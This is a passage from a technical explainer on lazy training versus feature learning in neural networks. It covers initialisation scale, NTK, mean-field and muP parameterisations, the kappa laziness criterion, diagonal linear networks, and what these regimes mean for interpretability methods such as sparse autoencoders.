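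Networks at both extremes of initialisation scale learned the task, and the lazy ones learned up to ten times faster. The output weights changed substantially in both, but the input weights did so only in the networks that started with small weights.

Flesch and colleagues called a hidden unit task-specific if it responded to at least some images in one context and to none in the other. With small starting weights, up to about 60% of the hidden units became task-specific, and their input weights lined up with the position that mattered in their context. The lazy networks had a more mixed set of response patterns.

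The removal test separated the two regimes more sharply. In the feature-learning networks, silencing all the task-specific units cut accuracy to about 70%, the level a network can reach by applying one compromise rule in both contexts. Silencing only one context's units damaged performance only in that context, and silencing the units that responded in both contexts did no harm. In the lazy networks, it made little difference which group was silenced, so units that looked task-specific did not have a task-specific function.

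Across the whole hidden layer, the lazy networks' activations kept the layout of the inputs, with a full grid of horizontal and vertical positions for each context, as expected because a random layer roughly preserves the distances between its inputs. The feature-learning networks compressed each grid along the irrelevant direction, leaving two elongated shapes at right angles. Six principal components (the directions of greatest variation) captured 95% of the variance in their activations, and three of those were enough for full accuracy. The lazy networks needed nine components to capture the same share of variance and eight for full accuracy.

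Flesch and colleagues then compared these layouts with brain activity in 31 people who had learned to judge pictures of trees by their leaves in one context and by their branches in another. In parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, the similarities between activity patterns matched the squashed, right-angled layout. Activity in early visual cortex mostly followed the density of the branches, whatever the context. People with a clearer right-angled layout made fewer errors caused by the irrelevant feature. The scans measure populations of neurons, so they cannot show what a single neuron does. The frontal and parietal patterns also had more dimensions than the visual ones, which a simple reading of the network results would not predict.

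The researchers also reanalysed recordings of single neurons from two macaques that judged either colour or motion. In one animal, about 65% of the responsive neurons were selective for the relevant feature in one of the tasks. The other animal's neurons mainly reflected a single feature. (Flesch and colleagues later corrected the figures for these recordings, where they had swapped the colour and motion labels.)

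Other recordings look lazier, including those from a memory experiment described by Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022) in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*. The activity had nearly as many dimensions as possible, as if neurons mixed the task variables at random. Differences between people may follow the same divide. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* uses a mixture of lazy and feature-learning networks to model how much an old task carries over to a new one in different individuals. These results don't imply that brains start with large or small random weights. Flesch and colleagues use the weight scale to generate different layouts for comparison, not to model how neurons are initially connected.

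### Explanations that do not need units

A lazy network is in some ways easier to explain than a feature-learning one, as long as the explanation isn't about its hidden units. Its neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training, so we know the kernel's eigenfunctions before training starts. These are the patterns that the network learns independently of each other.

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) gives an approximate formula for these patterns. It applies to kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, which include the tangent kernels of wide fully connected networks. Let z_1, z_2 and so on be the principal components of the data, rescaled to variance 1, and let γ_1, γ_2 and so on be their original variances. The eigenfunctions are close to Hermite polynomials in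 the z's, such as z_1, z_1 z_2 and (z_1² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalue of each is a product of variances, which for these three examples is γ_1, γ_1 γ_2 and γ_1², times a constant that depends on the kernel and the polynomial's degree.

For example, if the first two variances are 0.4 and 0.1 and the constants are all 1, the eigenvalues are 0.4 for z_1, 0.16 for the quadratic in z_1, 0.1 for z_2 and 0.04 for z_1 z_2. The network therefore learns the curvature along the first component before the slope along the second. Karkada and colleagues proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and it was accurate enough on photographs to predict how test error falls as the training set grows. Fully connected networks in the feature-learning regime also learned these polynomials in the predicted order, so this kind of account can hold even where the kernel is no longer fixed.

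Researchers who study kernels call such patterns features, which can be confused with the nameable features that interpretability researchers look for. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) notes that the kernel definition of feature learning is mathematically precise but offers limited interpretability. For example, a polynomial in the principal components of a photograph may determine what the network learns but not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

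A direction across units could also have an interpretable role. The output weights (2/n)(w_i·v) from the earlier example define one such direction, and the layer's activations along it track v·x closely, although no single unit does. But the same random layer contains an equally good direction for u·x, or for any other linear function of the input. Finding the direction with a probe (a linear readout fitted by the researcher) shows that the information is available, as it was before training. Training contributed the output weights, which select one of these many directions.

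The third option is to explain a prediction by the training examples behind it. Adding up the changes in the output over the whole of lazy training gives

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_j c_j Θ(x, x_j),

where Θ is the tangent kernel and c_j is −1/N times the error on training example j, added up over the course of training. Every example therefore has an exact share in every prediction. Suppose that two training inputs lie 60° apart, with correct answers 1 and 0, and that the network's output starts at zero. With the kernel value of 0.47 for that angle, fitting both examples requires c_1 = 1.28 and c_2 = −0.60. On a new input 60° from each of them, the first example contributes 0.60 and the second −0.28, for a prediction of 0.32. The catch is that the similarities behind these shares take no account of the task.

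Outside the lazy regime this sum is no longer exact, but people use the same idea with a kernel computed from the trained weights. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, found that predictors built from approximate versions of this kernel can effectively stand in for the original networks, and used them to attribute predictions to training data. The approximation is necessary because the exact kernel takes too many computing resources. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, calculates that the gradients for 1,000 inputs, 100 output classes and 100 million weights would fill 40,000 gigabytes.

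Lin looked for interpretable features in the eigenvectors of such kernels, using networks that were not lazy. One network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 29, which it did using sine and cosine waves. The leading 56 eigenvectors matched waves in the two separate numbers almost perfectly, and the next 56 included the waves in their sum. The match with the sum emerged during training, but the waves in the separate numbers were present from the start because of the kernel's structure. So even in the kernel's eigenvectors, a recognisable feature may not have been learned.

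### Readable features in random transformers

The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its hidden units, called latents, each switch one direction on or off, and researchers hope that each latent will respond to one concept even where the original units do not.

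Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights, including the models' actual starting weights. A random transformer is the extreme case of a lazy one, because its units have not changed at all.

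A large language model read text that activated each of 100 sampled latents per autoencoder and wrote a description of what the latent responded to. Then, using only that description, it judged whether highlighted words in new text activated the latent. In many settings, latents from random transformers scored about as well as latents from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance only in a control where each word received a new random code every time it appeared, so there was no consistent input to describe.

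The random networks' latents were readable because, at every depth, they tended to respond to only one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, for example in phrases about economic development. Some trained latents responded to a wide range of words and still had an accurate description, whereas in the random networks a wider range usually went with a worse score. Words are already sparse, meaningful units of text, and a random network may preserve that structure or even sharpen it. Heap and colleagues found some support for both mechanisms in small simulations but did not settle which dominates.

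A high average score therefore shows that people can describe the latents, but not whether training contributed to this. The scores do sometimes distinguish trained networks from random ones. The random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores differed clearly between trained and random one-layer transformers. They also stress that trained models may well contain learned features that these averages miss.

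In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models and kept parts of the autoencoder, rather than the transformer, at or near random values. In the best version, every dictionary direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version scored close to an unrestricted autoencoder on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on picking out known concepts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). They suggest that sparse autoencoders may train lazily, since the loss levels off early, while the directions are still near where they began.

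However, a cosine of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn by 37° and to acquire a component of 0.6 along something meaningful. In the 2,304 dimensions of the main model Korznikov and colleagues studied, a random direction typically has a component of 0.02, so these directions could become nearly 30 times better aligned than chance. When they froze the directions completely, the autoencoder could still pick out concepts about as well as the unrestricted version in some settings, but it captured only 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%, and was clearly worse at editing facts.

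## Which settings decide whether a network is lazy?

A network trains lazily when its loss can fall a long way before the gradients of its output change much. This depends on the output multiplier, the width, the sizes of the starting weights and the labels, and the balance between a unit's input and output weights. For a two-layer network, one formula captures most of these effects.

### A criterion from a single gradient step

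Let f be the list of the network's outputs on the training examples and y the list of correct answers. Df contains the first derivatives of f with respect to every weight, which are the fixed features of the linearised network, and D²f contains the second derivatives. Chizat and colleagues derived the formula by comparing the fractional decrease in the loss L with the fractional change in Df during one small training step. Training is lazy if the decrease in L is much larger than the change in Df.

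With learning rate η, a small step lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖². As a fraction of the loss, this is

η‖∇L‖² / L.

The step has length η‖∇L‖, and ‖D²f‖ is the fastest rate at which Df can change per unit of length. As a fraction of its own size, Df therefore changes by at most

η‖∇L‖ ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖.

The learning rate appears in both expressions, so it drops out of their ratio. For squared loss, L is ½‖f − y‖² and ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖Df‖ ‖f − y‖. Dividing the change in Df by the fall in the loss then gives half of

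κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights. Training is lazy if κ is far below 1.

In the worked example with 10,000 units, α = 0.01 and an error of 1, ‖Df‖² is the value of the tangent kernel at the single input, which is 1. Away from the kink in the ReLU, the only nonzero second derivatives are those taken with respect to a unit's output weight and one of its own input weights, so ‖D²f‖ = α and κ = 0.01. The direct calculation earlier gave an error of about 0.001 for the linear approximation, so κ is a conservative estimate.

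A small κ is sufficient for lazy training but not necessary, because ‖D²f‖ measures curvature in the direction where it is greatest, and the weights may never move in that direction. For example, the model f = θ + 50u², with both weights starting at 0 and a target of 1, has a second derivative of 100 with respect to u, and κ is also 100. But the first derivative with respect to u is 100u, which is zero at the start, so u never moves and the model trains exactly like a linear one.

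Chizat and colleagues also bounded the gap between the network and its linearisation over multiple steps. For squared loss, the gap after K steps is at most about K²κ times the initial error. With κ = 0.01, this bound is about as large as the initial error after ten steps, so it is no longer informative. They proved a stronger result for networks that start with zero output and whose initial features can fit any set of labels. In that case, the gap stays of order 1/α throughout training. Both theorems assume smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU.

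### Output multiplier, weight size and width

Raising the output multiplier α scales Df and D²f by the same factor. Since κ has ‖Df‖² in the denominator, it falls as 1/α, provided the initial error doesn't grow.

Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, and κ changes as if α had been multiplied by the same factor. Doubling the weights of an eleven-layer network is therefore like multiplying α by 2,048, and increasing them by 10% is like multiplying α by nearly 3.

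Width enters through the number of terms in ‖Df‖². For one input of length 1, with standard Gaussian input weights and output weights of ±1, ‖Df‖² is close to nα² while ‖D²f‖ is still α. So

κ = |f₀(x) − y| / (nα),

where f₀ is the initial output. If the starting weights have typical size s instead of 1, nαs² replaces nα in the denominator.

With α = 1/√n, nα equals √n and grows from 10 at a width of 100 to 100 at a width of 10,000, so the network becomes lazier. With α = 1/n, nα stays at 1 at every width, which is the starting point for mean-field scaling and μP. Widening a network therefore makes it lazier only when α shrinks more slowly than 1/n. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings on a teacher–student task in 100 dimensions. Wide networks generalised poorly with 1/√n, whereas test error stayed close to zero with 1/n.

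Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, found the same dependence on ns² in matrix completion, where α is 1. They hid 40 of the 100 entries of a simple (rank-one) 10 × 10 matrix and trained a two-layer linear model to reproduce the other 60. The behaviour changed at around ns² = 1. Well below 1, the model learned a matrix close to the simplest one consistent with the visible entries. Well above 1, it fitted the visible entries but left its predictions for the hidden ones at their random starting values.

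### Why the initial output has to be small

The formula for κ contains the initial output, and a large α makes that output large too. In the two-layer example, f₀ is typically about 0.7α√n in size, so κ is at most around

0.7/√n + |y|/(nα).

Raising α shrinks only the second term. At a width of 100, κ levels off at about 0.07 however large α becomes, because at large α most of the error comes from the network's random output.

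Experimenters can remove this term by subtracting the initial output, as Chizat and colleagues did for their image classifiers. In their two-layer experiments, they instead paired units with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so that the units' outputs cancelled at the start. Paired units receive opposite gradients for their input weights, so these weights soon differ. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) report in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* that leaving the initial output in place makes no difference at ordinary or small multipliers, but that training fails to converge at very large ones.

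Feature learning also requires a small initial output, but for a different reason. The output has to change by about 1, and the smaller the output weights are, the more the hidden activations must change to achieve this. Smaller output weights also make the initial output smaller. In Karkada's scaling argument for wide networks, the overall change in a hidden layer is inversely proportional to the size of the initial output. Each activation moves by roughly 1/√n if that output is about 1, and by roughly 1 if it is about 1/√n.

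### What happens to the units

Chizat and colleagues plotted these changes for ReLU students learning from a teacher with three units and two-dimensional inputs. In one version, the student had 200 units and 200 training examples. When its starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 (ns² = 2), the units moved a long way and gathered along the teacher's three directions. With a standard deviation of 2 (ns² = 800), the student fitted the data almost perfectly while its units stayed close to where they began.

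In the 2026 reproduction by Simon and colleagues, changing the output multiplier instead (nα of 0.1 versus 30) had the same effect, so the two controls appear interchangeable in practice.

More training data does not fix the poor performance of a lazy student network. Chizat and colleagues also ran their experiment with 50 units and 100 input dimensions using new examples at every step, which ruled out overfitting. Students with small initial weights did well, while those with large initial weights got stuck at a high loss because 50 nearly frozen units cannot represent the teacher. At intermediate scales, learning was so slow that the loss was still falling when the experiment ended.

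### Where the crossover lies

Geiger and colleagues mapped the boundary in deeper networks by training fully connected networks with three hidden layers to sort 10,000 images of clothing into two groups. They varied the multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths. Their formula also divides the output by √n, and they place the boundary where their multiplier is about 1/√n. In the notation used here, this is where nα is about 1.

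The curves of rescaled test error against nα coincided for different widths, as did the curves for the change in the tangent kernel. This change was as large as the initial kernel at the same crossover. Beyond the crossover, the relative change fell as 1/(nα), and by nα = 1,000 the test error matched that of a kernel frozen at initialisation. The crossover is gradual, and a network with nα = 10 is not fully lazy.

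They explain the boundary by comparing two times. When the loss is divided by the square of the multiplier, as in Chizat and colleagues' experiments, a lazy network fits its data in a time, taken here as 1, that doesn't depend on the width or the multiplier. The hidden pre-activations take a time of about nα to change substantially. If nα is large, training therefore ends before the units change much, whereas if it is small, the units change first and the loss then drops sharply. When nα was below about 0.0001, however, results varied greatly between random starts and the test error rose steeply.

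Woodworth and colleagues saw a similar transition on handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 5,000 ReLU units. They drew the weights by He initialisation and multiplied them all by a constant. Every network fitted the training data perfectly. The test error was about 1.4% for constants up to 2 and about 2.4% for constants of 50 or more. Training only the output weights gave 2.7%, so the networks with large starting weights gained little from training their hidden units.

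Woodworth and colleagues also analysed a model simple enough that they could work out by hand whether training spreads the computation over many units or concentrates it in a few. Test errors and kernels can locate the boundary between lazy training and feature learning, but they cannot show how the computation is distributed.

### One data point and two solutions

In this model, called a diagonal linear network, each input x_i has two hidden units of its own and there is no activation function. One unit has input and output weights both equal to u_i and contributes u_i² x_i to the output. The other has weights of size v_i with opposite signs and contributes −v_i² x_i. The whole network is therefore a linear function,

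f(x) = Σ β_i x_i, with β_i = u_i² − v_i².

Every u_i and v_i starts at the same value s, so every β_i starts at zero.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 0.5) with the correct answer y = 1. Any pair with β₁ + 0.5β₂ = 1 fits it perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 2) and everything on the line between them. Gradient descent with tiny steps makes each u_i grow at a rate proportional to x_i and to its own current size, while v_i shrinks in the same way. At every moment of training,

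u_i = s exp(νx_i/2), v_i = s exp(−νx_i/2) and β_i = 2s² sinh(νx_i),

where ν is a single number that rises from zero until the example fits. Solving for ν gives the final weights:

| Starting size s | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

With s = 10, training is lazy because u₁ only has to rise from 10 to 10.02 and u₂ from 10 to 10.01. Exponential growth is nearly linear over such short distances, so each β_i ends up proportional to its x_i. With s = 0.01, u₁ has to grow a hundredfold to reach 1. In the same time u₂, which grows at half the rate, increases only tenfold to 0.1, and its square is 0.01, so almost all of the fit comes from the first input.

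The result for s = 10 is close to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and the result for s = 0.01 is close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. For any number of inputs and examples, Woodworth and colleagues proved that if training reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

s² Σ q(β_i/s²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

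For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, and for large z it grows like |z| log|z|. Changing s therefore moves the network smoothly between the two preferences.

The preference matters when only a few inputs are relevant. If r of the d inputs determine the answer, a network with a small enough s needs on the order of r log d examples, while a lazy one needs on the order of d.

However, s may have to be extremely small. If the example is x = (1, 0.9) instead, s = 0.01 still gives weights of about (0.73, 0.30), because the second weight grows almost as fast as the first. To bring β₂ down to 0.01, s would have to be about 10^-10. Starting so close to zero also slows training, since all the gradients vanish when the weights are zero. Woodworth and colleagues proved that some problems require exponentially small starting weights. The requirement is much milder with three or more layers, which may be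 one benefit of depth.

Each unit in this model is wired to a single input, so it cannot learn its own feature. But the starting scale can still determine whether, after training, one unit contributes most of the output or several share it.

### The balance between input and output weights

In all these examples, a single number sets the overall size of the weights. But if we multiply a ReLU unit's output weight a_i by 100 and divide its input weights w_i by 100, its initial contribution to the output, α a_i φ(w_i·x), stays the same, while the unit trains very differently.

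The difference persists because of a conservation law. From the gradients of the two-layer network, a training example with error e changes a_i² at the rate −2αe a_i φ(w_i·x) and ‖w_i‖² at the rate −2αe a_i φ′(w_i·x)(w_i·x). For a ReLU or a linear unit, φ′(z)z equals φ(z), so the two rates are the same. The relative scale

a_i² − ‖w_i‖²

therefore keeps its initial value throughout training, as long as the steps are small. Larger steps and random batches of data break the law.

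In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) call a start upstream if this quantity is positive, balanced if it is zero and downstream if it is negative. The table compares three units that contribute equally little to the output, since |a|‖w‖ = 0.01 in each.

| Start | \|a\| | ‖w‖ | a² − ‖w‖² | a² + ‖w‖² | \|a\|/‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
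| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Downstream | 0.001 | 10 | −100 | 100 | 0.0001 |

For one linear unit with standardised inputs, κ is the distance to the target divided by a² + ‖w‖². If the distance is about 1, κ is about 50 for the balanced start and 0.01 for the other two. An imbalance in either direction can therefore make a linear network lazy even when its initial output is tiny.

*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* reaches the same conclusion for diagonal networks.

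The 2021 paper shows that the outcome there depends on the sum of the squares of a unit's two starting weights, not on their product. In the example with x = (1, 0.5), starting both weights of every unit at 0.1 leads to (0.95, 0.10). Starting one at 10 and the other at 0.001 gives the same product but leads to (0.80, 0.40), the lazy solution.

The two unbalanced starts are lazy in different ways. Kunin and colleagues solved the equations for the single linear unit exactly. From an upstream start, the input weights turn quickly towards the target. With a = 10 and a target of length 1, w grows from 0.001 to about 0.1 and becomes fully aligned, but the tangent kernel barely changes because a² dominates it. So a lazily trained unit can become aligned from a random starting direction if its input weights start out tiny compared with its output weight. From a downstream start, w hardly turns at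 first. The output weight adjusts to give the best fit along the random direction of w, and only much later does w slowly rotate towards the target. This delay is longer when the imbalance is larger.

In a ReLU network, the direction of w also determines which inputs activate the unit. The last column of the table gives the relative speed at which a given error turns w. An upstream ReLU unit turns very quickly, which switches it on for some inputs and off for others. This changes the tangent kernel, so the network learns features even though its weights move only a short distance. The effect depends on the kink in the ReLU, so calculating κ as if the activation function were smooth leaves this effect out. A downstream ReLU unit keeps its direction and changes only the size of its contribution, much like a random feature. An imbalance towards the output weights therefore speeds up feature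 learning in ReLU networks, while the opposite imbalance suppresses it.

Kunin and colleagues tested this by repeating the teacher–student experiment in two dimensions. At the same small overall scale, students with an upstream start aligned closely with the teacher's directions, while those with a downstream start did not align at all. In 100 dimensions, small upstream starts also gave the lowest test loss.

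They then changed the balance in more practical networks, usually by shrinking the first layer's starting weights and enlarging the last layer's to match. In trained image classifiers, the first layer's filters often resemble edge detectors, which are among the easiest units to interpret. Shifting the balance upstream strengthened this resemblance, and shifting it downstream weakened it. In a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, shrinking only the embedding's starting weights, less than 6% of the total, made the network generalise much sooner. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, so the results for deeper networks are supported only by experiments.

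Woodworth and colleagues seem to contradict this, but they held a different quantity fixed. They found that the balance between layers affects the solution only when the overall scale is large. They trained networks of 10,000 ReLU units on a few points along a line. With large starting weights, the networks drew smooth curves whose shape depended on the balance. With very small ones, they joined the points with straight lines whatever the balance. Kunin and colleagues held a² − ‖w‖² fixed, whereas Woodworth and colleagues kept the ratio of the weights fixed as they shrank them, so this difference shrank towards zero and every start became nearly balanced.

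Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with many units and outputs. Let W₁ and W₂ be the matrices of input and output weights. If W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ starts as a multiple λ of the identity matrix, it stays that way throughout training. A task of this kind splits into independent components with strengths σ, and the rates that govern learning are

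√(σ² + λ²/4).

For two components with strengths 3 and 1, the rates are 3 and 1 when λ = 0, so the network learns the stronger component well before the weaker one. When λ = 20, the rates are 10.4 and 10.05, so the network learns both at almost the same speed. In wide networks, a common random initialisation approximately satisfies the assumption about the starting weights.

### Labels, learning rates and training time

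Label size matters because κ contains the initial error. If the initial output is zero, multiplying every label by 10 multiplies κ by 10, which has the same effect as dividing α by 10. In the diagonal example, changing the correct answer from 1 to 100 while keeping s = 1 gives weights of about (95, 10), which have the same proportions as the solution for s = 0.1 with the original label. Changing the units of the targets can therefore take a network out of the lazy regime.

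The learning rate cancelled out of κ only because the step was small. In the worked example, where the tangent kernel is 1, a step with learning rate η multiplies the linearised network's error by 1 − η, so any rate above 2 makes that error grow. If the real network still converges at such a rate, its kernel must have shrunk during training, so the training was not lazy.

Using different learning rates for the two layers changes their effective relative scale. If η_w is the rate for the input weights and η_a the rate for the output weights, the conserved quantity becomes η_w a² − η_a‖w‖². So raising η_w turns a balanced start into an upstream one without changing the starting weights.

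In classification, the length of training also affects whether a network is lazy, because training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the outputs. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that a network trained for long enough on this kind of loss reaches the feature-learning solution, however large its starting weights were.

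## How do mean-field and maximal-update scalings let very wide networks learn features?

Wider networks tend to perform better, but under NTK scaling, widening a network makes its training lazier. NTK scaling multiplies the output by 1/√n, where n is the width, so each unit moves less during training as n grows. Mean-field scaling multiplies the output by 1/n instead and raises the learning rate in proportion to n, which keeps each unit's movement the same size at every width.

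### The same step with a multiplier of 1/n

Take the earlier network of 10,000 ReLU units, with one training example and a correct answer 1 higher than the output, and change α from 0.01 to 0.0001. The tangent kernel at the input falls from 1 to 0.0001, so a step with a learning rate of 1 would remove only a ten-thousandth of the error. A learning rate of 10,000 makes up for this. The input weights of an active unit then change by

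10,000 × 0.0001 × a_i x = a_i x,

and its pre-activation moves by 1, upwards if a_i is +1 and downwards if a_i is −1. Pre-activations are only about 1 in size to begin with.

| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier α | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 10,000 |
| Typical size of the initial output | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| Move in each active unit's pre-activation | 0.01 | 1 |
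| Turn of its weight vector, for d = 100 | 0.06° | 6° |
| Units that switch off | about 20 | about 1,700 |
| Rise in the output | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Feature kernel at the training input, before and after | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.94 |

The linear approximation predicts a rise of exactly 1 in both columns. Under mean-field scaling, the prediction is off by 6% because many units cross zero and stop contributing.

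The upward and downward moves still cancel to first order in the feature kernel. But the kernel contains squared activations, and a move of size δ raises an active unit's squared activation by δ² on average. This increase is 0.0001 under NTK scaling and 1 under mean-field scaling.

For a general multiplier α, a learning rate of 1/(nα²) keeps the speed of training constant, and one step then moves the pre-activations by about 1/(nα). Atanasov and colleagues obtain the same relation for deep networks. Because of this relation, the multiplier can't shrink faster than 1/n. With α = n^-1.5, one step would move the pre-activations by √n, which is 100 at this width and grows without limit in wider networks.

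### A population instead of a list of units

With α = 1/n, the output is an average over the units. Renumbering the units or replacing each one with two copies doesn't change this average, so only the distribution of the pairs (a_i, w_i) matters. In 2018, several groups worked out how that distribution changes during training.

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, began by expanding the average squared error:

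mean of (f − y)² = mean of y² + (2/n) Σ V(i) + (1/n²) Σ U(i, j).

Here V(i) is minus the mean of y a_i φ(w_i·x), and U(i, j) is the mean of the product of a_i φ(w_i·x) and a_j φ(w_j·x). The expression has the same form as the energy of a gas of n particles. V pulls each unit towards weights whose contribution correlates with the correct answer, and U pushes apart units that make the same contribution.

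As n grows and the steps shrink, the gas becomes a smooth density ρ over the possible weights. Apart from a factor for the learning rate, it obeys

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ), with Ψ(a, w) = mean of (f(x) − y) a φ(w·x).

Each unit moves downhill on Ψ. Ψ depends on the network's current errors, and therefore on all the units together, but each unit supplies only 1/n of the output and has almost no influence on Ψ alone. The large learning rate is built into this set-up, because Mei and colleagues leave the factor 1/n out of the gradient, and Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, multiply the gradient by the number of units.

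Since n does not appear in the equation, the number of training steps a task needs doesn't depend on the width. Mei and colleagues show that the density describes a finite network well if the number of units is much larger than the number of weights per unit and the training steps are small enough.

The average squared error is a convex function of ρ, so it has no bad local minima if ρ can change in any way. But gradient descent moves units continuously and cannot make one jump to a distant region, so training can still get stuck. Chizat and Bach proved that training converges to a global minimum if the starting distribution is spread widely enough, the activation function scales suitably (as the ReLU does) and the flow converges at all. Their theorem does not give the number of units or the training time needed, but in their experiments fairly few units were enough, and training them worked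 far better than fitting output weights on a very large set of fixed ones. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018) found in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* that the remaining approximation error falls as 1/n, and confirmed this on a target function from physics in up to 25 dimensions.

In one of Mei and colleagues' examples, the inputs come from two classes, both centred on zero, that differ only in how far the points typically lie from the centre. Mei and colleagues trained 800 units on such data in 40 dimensions. The data look the same from every direction, so in the limit the distribution of weights does too throughout training, and only the lengths of the weight vectors change. The measured lengths closely matched the equation's predictions. For some differences in spread between the classes, the best possible distribution gives every weight vector the same length and spreads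 the directions uniformly. The layer has then adapted to its task even though no direction is more relevant to the answer than any other.

### Exponents for every layer

Networks with several hidden layers offer many more choices of scaling. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified a large family of them. A parameterisation, in their sense, is a rule for how multipliers, starting weights and learning rates change with the width n. The weights that layer l applies to its inputs are n^(−A_l) times a set of trainable weights, which start with standard deviation n^(−B_l). The learning rate is η n^(−C), where η doesn't depend on n. (Yang and Hu write these exponents as a, b and c. Capitals avoid a clash with the output weights a_i.)

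| | Standard | NTK | Mean-field (one hidden layer) | μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: first, middle, output layer | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, –, 1 | −1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| B: first, middle, output layer | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, –, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Starting size of output weights, with multiplier | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n |
| r | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Infinite-width limit | fixed kernel | fixed kernel | feature learning | feature learning |

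Different exponents can describe the same training process. If we add a number θ to every A, subtract it from every B and subtract 2θ from C, the network computes the same function at every step. With θ = −1/2, the mean-field exponents become those of μP, the maximal-update parameterisation, so the two are identical for one hidden layer. Once the multipliers are included, the starting sizes of the weights below the output layer are the same in all four columns, so the starting networks differ only in their output weights.

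The exponent r says how far the activations in the last hidden layer move during training, which is by about n^(−r). We can find it by following a gradient step through the network. The gradient that reaches a hidden unit is proportional to the weights of the output layer. These have size n^(−(A_out + B_out)) at the start, and an update adds a change of size n^(−(2A_out + C)). The learning rate contributes a factor n^(−C). The layer's own multiplier enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the layer applies its new weights, for a factor n^(−2A_l). Finally, a layer that receives input from n hidden units adds up n changes in the same direction, which multiplies the result by n. The first layer has only d inputs and gets no such boost. The layer that moves the most determines the total, so

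r = min(A_out + B_out, 2A_out + C) + C + min(2A_1, 2A_2 − 1, …, 2A_L − 1),

where L is the number of hidden layers. For n = 10,000, r = 1/2 gives moves of 0.01 and r = 0 gives moves of order 1, in agreement with the one-step calculation.

### Either features or a fixed kernel

Yang and Hu call a parameterisation stable if activations and outputs stay bounded as the width grows, and nontrivial if the output changes during training. Stability requires r to be at least 0. Their main theorem says that every stable, nontrivial parameterisation in the family does one of two things in the limit of infinite width:

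- If r = 0, the hidden activations and the feature kernel change during training.
- If r > 0, the output follows gradient descent with a kernel that never changes.

The theorem rules out two other outcomes that might have seemed possible. In one, the activations rotate without changing the feature kernel. In the other, the output follows a more complicated rule, such as a second-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights.

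One consequence is that any feature-learning limit must have an initial output of zero. Another is that pretraining doesn't help in the kernel regime. Pretraining means training a network on one task and reusing its hidden layers for another. If the new task involves only fitting a fresh linear readout, the result depends entirely on the feature kernel, which in this regime is the same as before pretraining. Yang and Hu prove that pretraining still doesn't help in this limit if the whole network is trained further on the new task.

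The proof covers fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed version of the ReLU. The number of training steps and the input dimension stay fixed while the width goes to infinity. Some condition on the activation function is necessary, because a two-layer linear network that trains only its input weights is a counterexample. Its output is linear in those weights, so training follows a fixed kernel exactly, however far the hidden activations move.

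The division is also sharp only at infinite width. Karkada points out that in a finite network, behaviour changes smoothly between the two extremes. A parameterisation with r = 0.1 approaches the kernel regime as width grows, but its activations would still move by about 0.4 at a width of 10,000 and 0.25 at a width of a million. So the networks people train with the standard parameterisation aren't necessarily lazy, even though it has a kernel limit.

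### From standard scaling to μP

Yang and Hu's fix for the standard parameterisation shows what goes wrong with it. In a network with two hidden layers of width n = 10,000, where only the weights between the hidden layers train, a learning rate of 1/√n moves the activations in the second hidden layer by about 1, as we would like, but moves the output by about 100.

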